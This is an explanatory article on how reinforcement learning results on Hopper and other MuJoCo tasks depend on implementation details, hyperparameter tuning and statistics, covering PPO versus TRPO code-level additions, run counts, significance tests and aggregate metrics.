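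Within the published grid, the choice of settings affected success on Hopper about as much as the choice of seed. The grid was narrow, with step sizes only from 0.01 to 0.025, so it shows little about how ARS would perform with poorly chosen settings on an unfamiliar task. ARS has nevertheless been used beyond the benchmark. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (November 2026) uses it to train a controller modelled on a rat's nervous system, citing its few hyperparameters and the ease with which it handles weights that must stay fixed or keep the same sign.

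Off-policy algorithms have since weakened the claim about sample use. In Raffin and colleagues' tests, SAC's average after a million steps was higher than 3,909, the best Hopper score that Mania and colleagues got from ARS with any setting. Some recent results are lower. *ProDVI* (2026) lists 3,009 for a version of TD3, another off-policy algorithm, with enlarged networks and 2,926 for a similar version of SAC, both after a million steps on Hopper-v5. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) reports 2,398 for PPO, averaged over ten seeds. These scores are close to those of ARS after a million steps, which were 3,047 on its three tuning seeds and 2,538 in Raffin and colleagues' ten runs. On HalfCheetah, however, the SAC score in *ProDVI* is 14,824, more than twice the best that Mania and colleagues got from ARS.

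### Whether an easy task is a bad test

In a blog post about the ARS results, Recht (2018) concluded that the MuJoCo tasks "are easy" and that conferences should stop using these scores to decide which papers to accept. He partly blamed MuJoCo's smoothed contact forces, which make walking easier than it is for real robots.

Hopper is more useful for exposing unreliable learning than for demonstrating that a complicated method is necessary. A high score is not evidence that the task needs a deep network, since a linear policy with 33 weights can also achieve one. It also doesn't show that a policy can balance in general, since the policy may fail after one push. But a general algorithm is not designed on the assumption that a linear policy is enough, and it still has to find good values for thousands of parameters. Hopper scores reflect how well algorithms do this, as the gap between SAC's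 4,039 and DDPG's 1,240 shows.

Mania and colleagues wanted researchers to tune on some problems and evaluate on others, which a single fixed Hopper does not allow. They proposed adding the linear quadratic regulator as a benchmark. It is a classic control problem with linear equations of motion and a quadratic cost. Researchers can generate as many versions as they like and calculate the best possible score for each, whereas nobody knows the highest possible score on Hopper. On one version, ARS found nearly optimal controllers, but a method that first estimated the equations of motion needed orders of magnitude less data.

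## How much of PPO's lead over TRPO came from code details

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) presented PPO as a simpler successor to TRPO that learned from less data. On Hopper, PPO's average learning curve peaked at about 2,300 points within a million steps and TRPO's at about 2,000, according to values that Mania and colleagues took from published plots.

An algorithm's score also depends on many decisions in the code that have little to do with the algorithm itself. Suppose researchers write new code for a new algorithm, choose better initial weights, rescale the rewards, and compare the result with older code that does neither. The difference in scores then combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the other changes. The second effect can be large. In the McGill studies, TRPO's score on Hopper more than doubled from one codebase to another.

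Differences between implementations still affect PPO's results. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with the same hyperparameters. Three of them beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15 per cent. The three better implementations still differed significantly in nine games. One cause was that their maximum episode lengths differed, and setting these to the same value removed the difference in three of the nine games.

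Hundal and colleagues also used another codebase to repeat three of the DDPG experiments that Islam and colleagues had run on HalfCheetah. Two of the three conclusions changed. The network with layers of 400 and 300 units no longer beat one with two layers of 100, and multiplying the rewards by a constant no longer made a difference.

### What PPO changed on paper

PPO and TRPO both update the policy to increase the average of r × A. The ratio r is the new policy's probability of taking an action divided by the old policy's, and the advantage A estimates how much better the action turned out than the old policy's average.

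TRPO's limit on the KL divergence requires a fairly elaborate calculation for every update. PPO drops this constraint and changes the objective:

L = average of min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Ordinary gradient steps can maximise L, and PPO makes several passes over the same data before collecting more. The table shows what the formula does for a good action and a bad one:

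| Advantage A | Ratio r | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller of the two | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nothing to gain from raising r further |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Still pushes r up |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Nothing to gain from lowering r further |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Still pushes r down |

Because the formula takes a minimum, it ignores a large change in the ratio when the change would improve the objective, but counts it in full when the change would make the objective worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports that in the first policy update on Hopper, the clipped objective was highest at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy. The formula later spread to language model training, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the starting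 point for an alternative.

Clipping does not keep the ratio within its range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. In their Humanoid runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small.

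### Nine additions in the code

Engstrom and colleagues then compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's code. They found nine features that the paper did not mention or mentioned only in passing, and that the TRPO code used for comparison lacked:

- **Observation normalisation and observation clipping.** The code normalises the observations much as ARS does, then cuts off extreme values, usually at −10 and 10.
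- **Reward scaling and reward clipping.** The code divides each reward by a running measure of how much the returns vary, then cuts off extreme values.
- **Value clipping.** The code discourages the value function from moving far from its previous predictions in one update.
- **Initialisation.** The initial weights follow a special scheme, with a different scale for different layers.
- **Learning-rate decay.** On some tasks, the learning rate shrinks as training proceeds.
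- **Gradient clipping.** The code caps the overall size of each gradient.
- **Tanh activations.** The networks use the hyperbolic tangent between layers.

Reward scaling shows how much effect such a feature can have. The code keeps a running sum R, which it multiplies by 0.99 at each step before adding the new reward. R climbs from 1 towards 100 for a Hopper that stands still and earns 1 point per step, and towards 380 for one that hops at 2.8 m/s. The code divides every reward by the standard deviation of all the values of R so far, which keeps the value function's targets in a similar range as the robot improves.

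Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine features (value clipping, reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay) in all 16 combinations on Walker2d and Humanoid, because testing every combination of all nine would have taken too much computation. For each combination they searched for the best learning rate and trained five agents. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay each had a large effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three. They found no such benefit from value clipping.

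### Dividing up the lead

The main experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions by comparing four programs: PPO with the additions, PPO without them (PPO-M, for "minimal"), TRPO without them, and TRPO with them (TRPO+). Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents, with a 95 per cent interval in brackets.

| Program | Additions | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
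|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 806 (785 to 827) |
| PPO-M | no | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO+ | yes | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |
| TRPO | no | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 586 (576 to 596) |

A conventional comparison of PPO with TRPO would show a lead of 470 points on Hopper. Putting the additions into TRPO first gains 423 points, and then switching the algorithm to PPO gains another 47. If the algorithm is switched first, the switch gains 99 points and the additions gain 371. Averaged over the two orders, the additions account for 84 per cent of the lead and the algorithm for 16 per cent.

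| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Additions first, then algorithm | Algorithm first, then additions | Additions' average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 470 | 423, then 47 | 99, then 371 | 84% |
| Walker2d | 501 | 259, then 242 | −56, then 557 | 81% |
| Humanoid | 220 | 444, then −224 | 88, then 132 | 131% |

The share for Humanoid exceeds 100 per cent because PPO's algorithm lowered the score on average. TRPO with the additions beat PPO there by 224 points.

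The Hopper data don't establish that the choice of algorithm affected the score. The intervals for PPO and TRPO+ overlap, as do those for PPO-M and TRPO, while adding or removing the nine features moved either algorithm's score well outside its interval. Engstrom and colleagues made the broader claim that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect on any of the three tasks once the nine features were held fixed. Their table contradicts this on Humanoid, where the intervals for PPO and TRPO+ are far apart, and probably on Walker2d.

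This comparison is also uneven, though less so than the original one between PPO and TRPO. The researchers kept PPO's additions as they were in OpenAI's code and tuned only a few other settings. For TRPO+, they also searched over which additions to use and included an extra one, a KL limit that can change during training. This gave TRPO+ more chances to find a good configuration, which may explain some of its strength on Humanoid.

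### PPO without the clipping

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether PPO needs clipping by setting ε to 10³², which in effect switches it off. On Hopper, PPO without clipping scored 2,371, compared with 2,513 for standard PPO and 2,142 for PPO-M, which has clipping but not the code-level additions. The version without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid but scored clearly lower on Walker2d, by 425 points. The paper nevertheless describes the overall difference as small.

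This seems to conflict with the PPO paper, where removing the clipping produced the worst result of all 11 settings. Learning rates probably explain the difference. The PPO researchers varied the clipping and penalty settings but left the learning rate fixed. Engstrom and colleagues retuned it, and for the version without clipping they chose rates about five to eight times lower than PPO's (0.00006 instead of 0.0003 on Hopper). Small steps keep the new policy close to the old one, which is what clipping was meant to do. The effect of removing one part of an algorithm can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers retune the rest.

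### A quarter of a million trained agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the same question on a larger scale. They wrote a single program with options for more than 50 design decisions and trained over 250,000 agents on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The program performed about as well as the PPO paper reported when every option was set to match OpenAI's PPO code.

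Choosing all the options at random produced agents that learned almost nothing, because one badly wrong value is enough to ruin a run. The researchers therefore sorted the options into eight groups, such as network design and normalisation. In each experiment they randomly varied the options in one group, along with the learning rate, and kept the rest at settings known to work. They trained three agents per configuration, averaged each agent's score over the whole of training, and took the median of the three averages. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations that used it. This is roughly the result a researcher could expect after tuning everything else in the group with 20 random tries.

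The most surprising result came from initialising the last layer of the policy network with weights 100 times smaller than usual, which raised the score on Humanoid by 66 per cent. With these weights, the torques before training centre on zero whatever the robot observes. Papers rarely mentioned this choice. The discount factor and the learning rate also mattered a great deal. Value clipping, a feature of OpenAI's code, made results worse at every threshold tested.

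Hopper differed from the other four tasks in two ways. Observation normalisation was crucial on the others but not on Hopper, although it had cut the number of episodes that ARS needed on Hopper by a factor of about 30. This discrepancy probably comes from the training methods. ARS shifts all its weights by similar amounts, so observations with large values dominate, while gradient-based training can adjust each weight separately. Hopper also did better with more initial random variation in the torques than the standard deviation of 0.5 that worked best on the other tasks. Tuning a program only on Hopper would therefore mislead a researcher about at least two settings.

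Andrychowicz and colleagues give PPO's clipped objective more credit than Engstrom and colleagues do. They compared it with several alternatives in the same program, and it came first on four tasks and near the top on HalfCheetah. When they tuned each objective's own settings, PPO kept a clear lead only on Ant and Humanoid. These results are compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' findings because TRPO was not among the alternatives. The two objectives that did worst, including the plain policy gradient, don't limit how much the policy can change. Having some limit appears to matter a lot, and much more than the choice between PPO's limit and TRPO's.

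The two studies disagree about some details. Learning-rate decay was important for Engstrom and colleagues but brought only small gains for Andrychowicz and colleagues, except on Ant. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that normalising the value function's targets lowered scores on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found that scaling the rewards helped. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that this was because they had switched off value clipping. If so, the effect of a feature depends on the rest of the implementation.

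### Details that appear only in the code

Reproducing PPO exactly takes more than the nine additions. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., 2022), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, links each detail to the line of OpenAI's code that contains it. Thirteen apply to all tasks and nine to robotics tasks such as Hopper. The rest concern Atari games, networks with memory, and actions that combine several discrete choices.

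One detail is a constant in Adam, the method that converts gradients into weight changes. The constant prevents division by zero and is also written ε, but it is unrelated to the clipping range. OpenAI's PPO code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. The PPO paper does not mention it, and users can change it only by editing the code.

Another detail affects every episode in which the robot is still hopping at the time limit. The value function should include the rewards that the robot would have gone on to earn, which come to about 380 at 3.8 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99. OpenAI's code treats these rewards as zero, as if the robot had fallen. Huang and colleagues consider this wrong but copied it so that their results would match OpenAI's. It may not matter on Hopper, since Andrychowicz and colleagues found that correct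 handling made no difference with a limit of 1,000 steps.

Even "OpenAI's code" can mean several different programs. OpenAI released its first version of PPO in July 2017, replaced it with a second in November, and kept revising that one until January 2020. Published Hopper scores for three of these versions are about 2,250, 2,316 and 2,449. PPO scores on Hopper from five other libraries range from about 2,000 to 2,719, after one to five million training steps. A sixth library, Tianshou, has a higher score, probably 3,128, but the post's table seems to list its robotics results in the wrong columns. The spread is wider on HalfCheetah, where scores range from 1,669 to 9,664, though the highest came after 44 million steps.

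### Unequal tuning

Hyperparameters can distort a comparison, as hidden code features can. If researchers carefully tune a new method but run the baseline with default settings, part of the measured lead comes from the tuning. The rllab comparison had this problem in 2016, when Duan and colleagues searched for good settings for most algorithms but not for DDPG. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, which should receive at least as much tuning as the new method.

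Tuning can create a lead even if the settings make no difference. The interval around PPO's Hopper score in the Engstrom study implies that single runs had a standard deviation of at least about 550 points. An average of five runs would then have a standard deviation of about 250. If researchers try 30 equally good settings with five runs each and report the best, they can expect a score about 500 points above the true average by luck alone, which is more than PPO's whole lead over TRPO. Retraining with the chosen settings and new seeds would remove this bias.

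Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested how well tuned settings work on new seeds. In one experiment they tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upwards, where lower scores are better. An automatic tuning method found settings that scored 71 on the seed used for tuning, but such settings averaged 341 on ten new seeds. With random search, scores worsened less, from 78 to 137. A paper that reported scores on tuning seeds for its own method and on new seeds for the baseline would give its own method a large and undeserved advantage.

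They also found that almost every hyperparameter matters. They examined 126 combinations of algorithm (PPO, SAC or DQN), task and hyperparameter, and the worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven. Many papers tune just two or three hyperparameters, so a baseline can be weak because of a setting nobody tuned.

Good tuning can take few training runs. On three locomotion tasks in Brax (Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), the best automatic method used only 16 runs and ranked ahead of hand-tuned PPO settings. On a set of video games, it ranked ahead of a baseline tuned with 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same number of tuning runs and the same search space, and testing the chosen settings on separate seeds.

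### Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

An algorithm may look strong because researchers have tuned it separately for each task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure this. They first rescale the scores so that tasks are comparable, then calculate

sensitivity = (average score with the best settings for each task) − (best average score with one setting for all tasks)

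Suppose an algorithm has three possible settings. The first scores 0.9 on Hopper and 0.3 on Swimmer, the second scores 0.4 and 0.8, and the third scores 0.7 on both. Choosing the best setting for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the best single setting averages 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.15, which readers can't calculate if a paper reports only the 0.85.

Adkins and colleagues measured how sensitive PPO and six variants, each with an extra form of normalisation, were to their hyperparameters on Brax's Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Swimmer. For each algorithm and task, they tested 625 combinations of four hyperparameters with 200 runs each, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. Researchers often add normalisation in the belief that it makes an algorithm easier to tune. The three variants that normalised the advantages scored higher than PPO but were also more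 sensitive, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. No variant clearly improved both. The pattern stayed much the same when any one of the five tasks was left out, so it does not depend on Hopper.

Another option is to report the score for every tuning budget instead of a single tuned score. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a maze task. Its method succeeds 65 per cent of the time with one randomly chosen setting, 80 per cent after a search with 35 evaluations, and 84 per cent after 200. The full search adds 19 percentage points, which is more than the untuned method's 12-point lead over the best tuned baseline.

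An equal tuning budget can still put a method with more hyperparameters at a disadvantage. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gives each method 30 tuning trials of 20 seeds each, then trains each method's best configuration on up to 100 new seeds. The paper's own method has two hyperparameters in addition to the SAC-based settings it shares with the others, so its 30 trials have to cover a larger space. This disadvantage seems reasonable, since anyone who uses an algorithm with more settings will have to choose them too.

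### Whether the details are part of the algorithm

One can object that the distinction between PPO and its additions is artificial. People run complete programs, and on Hopper the complete PPO program beats the plain TRPO program by 470 points, whatever the reason. Engstrom and colleagues note that the additions deliberately change how training works, unlike a choice between two programming libraries. Huang and colleagues argue that PPO's clipped objective is still worth using because it performs about as well as TRPO's and takes less computation, an advantage that the score does not measure.

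This is a good argument for using PPO, but it makes the name harder to define. If the additions belong to the algorithm, "PPO" has to include a particular list of them, and a program that omits one, such as reward scaling, is a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues accept this and define the official PPO as the final revision of OpenAI's code, from January 2020. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the name far more loosely, for a training procedure that can take any objective, with clipping as the most common choice. Under that definition, Engstrom and colleagues' version without clipping is also PPO.

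Researchers can show that one program is better than another by comparing them whole, provided they identify the exact versions and tune both with equal care. To show that a new objective is the reason, they have to change only the objective, preferably within one codebase, and then retune. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) comes close to this in comparing a PPO variant with TRPO on tasks such as generating molecules. It tests TRPO both with previously published settings and with the PPO variant's method of estimating advantages. The PPO variant learned faster than TRPO in both cases, so its lead there cannot come from the advantage estimates alone.

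## How many runs a comparison on Hopper needs

Even when researchers run two algorithms in the same codebase and tune them with equal care, one can come out ahead by luck. More runs reduce that risk, but the McGill researchers who warned about it in 2017 did not work out how many a comparison needs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explained in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to calculate the number, which depends on how much the results vary from run to run and how small a difference the researchers want to detect.

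### The run as the unit of evidence

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained policy to one animal. A biologist studying how well the subspecies learns mazes needs many rats, because running one rat through the maze a hundred times shows only what that rat can do. Likewise, five training runs of PPO on Hopper give five independent samples of PPO's performance, even if each trained policy is then evaluated for 100 episodes. A researcher who treated the 500 episodes as independent could underestimate the uncertainty tenfold.

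Suppose five runs have a mean of 2,500 points and a standard deviation of 700. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. The standard error, which is 313 points here, measures how far that mean is likely to be from the algorithm's true mean. With 20 runs, the standard deviation would still be around 700, but the standard error would fall to about 157.

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends from the mean by a multiple of the standard error:

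mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

The multiplier t is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The five runs therefore give an interval from about 1,630 to 3,370. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true mean, provided the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

Patterson and colleagues advise against reporting standard errors, because a band of one standard error on either side of the mean is in effect a confidence interval with a low confidence level, only about 63 per cent with five runs. They think it better to choose a confidence level and report the matching interval. For readers who care about individual robots, they suggest a tolerance interval, which covers, with 95 per cent confidence, a chosen share of all the runs an algorithm could produce, such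 as 90 per cent. Unlike a confidence interval, its width does not shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

The mean can also be a score that hardly any run gets. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The mean score was about −425, but most runs scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. Hopper scores can split the same way when the robot hops to the end of the episode in some runs and falls or stands still in others.

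### False positives and missed differences

A statistical test assumes that two algorithms have the same true mean. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption holds. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, so false positives should occur in 5 per cent of comparisons between equally good algorithms. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

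Colas and colleagues demonstrated a false positive on HalfCheetah by comparing two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code as if they came from different algorithms. They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different standard deviations, and got p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points, so both methods indicated that one set was better.

To estimate how often this happens, they repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG, whereas the McGill researchers had split their ten runs only once. With five runs per group, Welch's test produced false positives slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, and the bootstrap did so about 10 per cent of the time.

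### A power calculation for Hopper

Suppose two algorithms each have a standard deviation of 700 points between runs, and their true means differ by 300. Both numbers are illustrative. The first is in line with the 650 to 800 points that Islam and colleagues reported for TRPO, and the second is what a robot gains by hopping 0.3 m/s faster for a full episode. The number of runs needed per algorithm is approximately

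n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / d)²

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With σ = 700 and d = 300, the formula gives 85.5, so each algorithm needs 86 runs.

| True difference | Runs per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 8 |
| 700 points | 16 |
| 500 points | 31 |
| 300 points | 86 |
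| 150 points | 342 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, and having to estimate it adds about one run to each row.

Solving the same formula for d gives the smallest difference that five runs can detect with 80 per cent power. It is 1,240 points, or about 1,400 after allowing for the small sample. Simulations in Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, support the larger figure. The table converts their results for the t-test and normally distributed scores into Hopper points, again with a standard deviation of 700:

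| Runs per algorithm | Power for 350 points | Power for 700 points | Power for 1,400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | above 99% |
| 50 | 69% | above 97% | above 99% |
| 100 | 94% | above 97% | above 99% |

Low power also makes published differences misleading. With five runs per algorithm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 443 points. If the true difference is 300 points, the worse algorithm will have the higher average about one time in four. To be significant in a t-test, the observed difference usually has to exceed about 1,020 points, more than three times the true one. A journal that accepted only significant results from five-run comparisons would therefore publish many exaggerated improvements.

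The standard deviation varies greatly between algorithms. Henderson and colleagues reported standard errors on Hopper that correspond to standard deviations of about 157 points for TRPO and 1,026 for DDPG. Detecting a difference of 300 points would take about six runs per algorithm if both had TRPO's standard deviation, and about 185 per algorithm if both had DDPG's.

These estimates come from only five runs, however, and a small pilot study tends to underestimate the spread. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a pilot of five runs could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40 per cent, leading researchers to plan 7 runs when they needed 17. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more runs than the formula gives.

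Small pilot studies are especially risky on Hopper because they can miss rare falls. If an algorithm's robot scores 3,800 in 92.5 per cent of runs, and in the rest falls at step 300 and scores 1,140, the standard deviation is about 700. But 68 per cent of five-run pilots would contain no falls, and the researchers would conclude that the algorithm's score does not vary.

Patterson and colleagues met this problem when they trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. About 5 per cent of runs scored very badly, so a sample of ten runs had a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. For one such sample, four methods of calculating a confidence interval gave intervals that excluded the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task, and 30 for an accurate average. They concluded that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that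 even 30 can be too few.

### TRPO against PPO with five runs each

In Henderson and colleagues' data, TRPO's 250-point lead over PPO was significant by a t-test (p = 0.033) but not by a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same ten scores (p = 0.209).

The published t-statistic of 2.57 implies that the lead had a standard error of about 97 points. If the true means were equal and the scores were normally distributed, a t-statistic at least this far from zero would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

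The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the order of the scores. At each score, it compares the fraction of each algorithm's runs that scored at or below that value, and it takes the largest gap between the two fractions. The gap for TRPO and PPO was 0.6. This would happen if, for example, four of the five PPO runs but only one of the five TRPO runs scored below 2,850.

With five runs each, the gap can only be a multiple of 0.2. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so it is possible to calculate the exact p-values by counting:

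| Largest gap | Divisions with a gap at least this large | Exact p | p in the McGill paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.079 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.357 | 0.209 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.873 | 0.697 |

The published values match an approximation intended for larger samples. When calculated exactly, the test can reach significance only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. The p-value of 0.209 is therefore very weak evidence that TRPO and PPO perform equally well. The test is also sensitive to differences in spread alone. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer advise in both of their papers against using it to decide which algorithm is better.

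A confidence interval is more informative than either p-value. Under the t-test's assumptions, the 95 per cent interval for TRPO's lead runs from about 26 to 474 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a negligible advantage to a substantial one.

This was also only one of several comparisons, because Henderson and colleagues tested all six pairs of four algorithms on each of four tasks. If the four algorithms were equally good, six independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. None of the six Hopper comparisons is significant at that level. Even TRPO's lead of 1,333 points over DDPG has a p-value of 0.033. The stricter level also raises the number of runs needed in the worked example from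 86 to 132.

### Choosing a test

The t-test assumes normally distributed scores, and Hopper scores often are not normal. In 2019, Colas and colleagues measured how several tests behave when this assumption fails. They drew simulated scores from normal, two-peaked and skewed distributions. They adjusted each pair of distributions to have the same mean or median, so every significant result was a false positive. They repeated each comparison 1,000 times at the 5 per cent level.

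| Test | Measured false positives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Slightly above 5% with two-peaked scores and fewer than 10 runs, up to about 10% with skewed scores | Preferred, with a stricter level such as 1% |
| Ordinary t-test | Slightly higher than Welch's | Use Welch's instead |
| Mann-Whitney test and ranked t-test | Above 10% for two-peaked scores with unequal spreads, and rising with more runs if only one distribution is skewed | Use only after checking the shapes of the distributions |
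| Permutation test | High with fewer than 5 runs | Use only with 10 runs or more |
| Bootstrap test | Very high unless there are more than 40 runs | Use only with 50 runs or more |

The Mann-Whitney test and the ranked t-test replace the scores with their ranks. Textbooks often recommend rank-based tests for data that are not normal, but these tests can fail when the two distributions have different shapes. This problem is likely on Hopper, where one algorithm may produce policies that hop reliably while another produces policies that alternate between hopping and falling.

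The permutation test repeatedly reassigns the scores to the two algorithms at random and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. The bootstrap test can only reuse the observed scores, so if none of five Hopper runs ended in a fall, no bootstrap sample can include a fall. A bootstrap interval from five normally distributed scores is typically about 37 per cent narrower than the corresponding t interval, so the intervals that Henderson and colleagues published for Hopper are probably too narrow.

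The bootstrap declares differences too readily, including when none exist, which can make it look more powerful than the t-test. In the 2019 simulations, with five runs and a difference of half a standard deviation, it had a power of 21 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the t-test. Colas and colleagues had considered 20 runs enough for the bootstrap in 2018, but they raised the minimum to 50 because of their later results.

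Colas and colleagues also trained SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean was higher by 0.93 standard deviations, and detecting that difference with 80 per cent power took 10 to 15 runs. This number does not transfer to Hopper, where the gap between the algorithms and the spread of their results may differ. The simulated false positive rates transfer better because they depend on the shape of the distributions, not on the task.

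### Pooling results from many tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) addresses papers that test an algorithm on many tasks with a few runs each. It recommends confidence intervals over significance tests because readers often take a non-significant result as proof that two algorithms perform equally well. With enough data, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

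Their method first rescales the scores so that tasks are comparable, then pools all runs from all tasks. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the pooled scores. To calculate an interval, they use a stratified bootstrap. They resample the runs separately within each task, recalculate the interquartile mean, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. They also draw a performance profile, a curve showing the fraction of runs above each possible score.

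Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with 100 runs of each algorithm on 26 Atari games, using a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of training per game. Pooling made the bootstrap much more reliable. Intervals for the combined score were accurate with about ten runs per game, while intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30, and for many games even 30 were too few. They then re-examined published comparisons on several benchmarks:

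| Benchmark | Published result | Result of the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 100,000 steps | CURL scores higher than DER | DER is better when both use the same scoring method |
| Atari, 100,000 steps | OTR scores higher than DER | DER may be better |
| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN beats Rainbow | Their intervals overlap heavily |
| Procgen, 16 video games | UCB-DrAC beats PLR | The chance of an improvement on a given game is 40 to 50% |
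| DeepMind Control Suite, six tasks | Eight of nine algorithms beat at least one other | Most do not consistently rank above those they claimed to beat |

The warning about averages without intervals also applies to Hopper, but the interquartile mean can be misleading on a single task. Suppose six of eight Hopper runs score 3,800 and two score 1,140. The ordinary mean is 3,135. The interquartile mean is 3,800, because it discards the two highest scores and the two lowest, which are both failures. Patterson and colleagues object to this use because they saw rare but catastrophic failures of DQN on nearly every task they tried, and they argue that removing these runs ignores a real weakness of the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, where it stops a few trivial or nearly impossible games from dominating the result.

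A performance profile suits Hopper better. For the same eight runs, it would show that all exceeded 1,000 points but only three-quarters exceeded 2,000, so readers could see how often the robot failed.

### Why the maximum favours unstable algorithms

The maximum return rewards fluctuation. Suppose ten evaluations late in a run of a steady algorithm have a mean of 3,000 points and a standard deviation of 100. For an unstable algorithm, the mean is 2,700 and the standard deviation is 500. If the evaluations are independent and normally distributed, the expected maximum of ten is

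mean + 1.54 × standard deviation

This comes to 3,154 for the steady algorithm and 3,470 for the unstable one. The unstable algorithm scores 300 points lower on average but appears 316 points better. The bias also grows with the number of evaluations, since the multiplier rises from 1.54 for ten to 2.51 for a hundred. Evaluations close together in training are not independent, so the real bias is usually smaller, but it still favours the algorithm that fluctuates more.

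Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, explained that choosing among trained policies by their maximum score creates the same bias. They trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games and played 100 games with each trained policy. Even a single policy's scores could vary widely or form two separate groups. On Hopper, one trained policy often scores much the same in every episode, so the maximum is raised mainly by changes to the policy during training.

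On Atari, CURL's published scores were the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result rose far above CURL's.

The TD3 paper took the peak of an average learning curve on Hopper. This causes less bias than averaging the peaks of separate runs, because averaging the curves first partly cancels the random fluctuations in ten independent runs.

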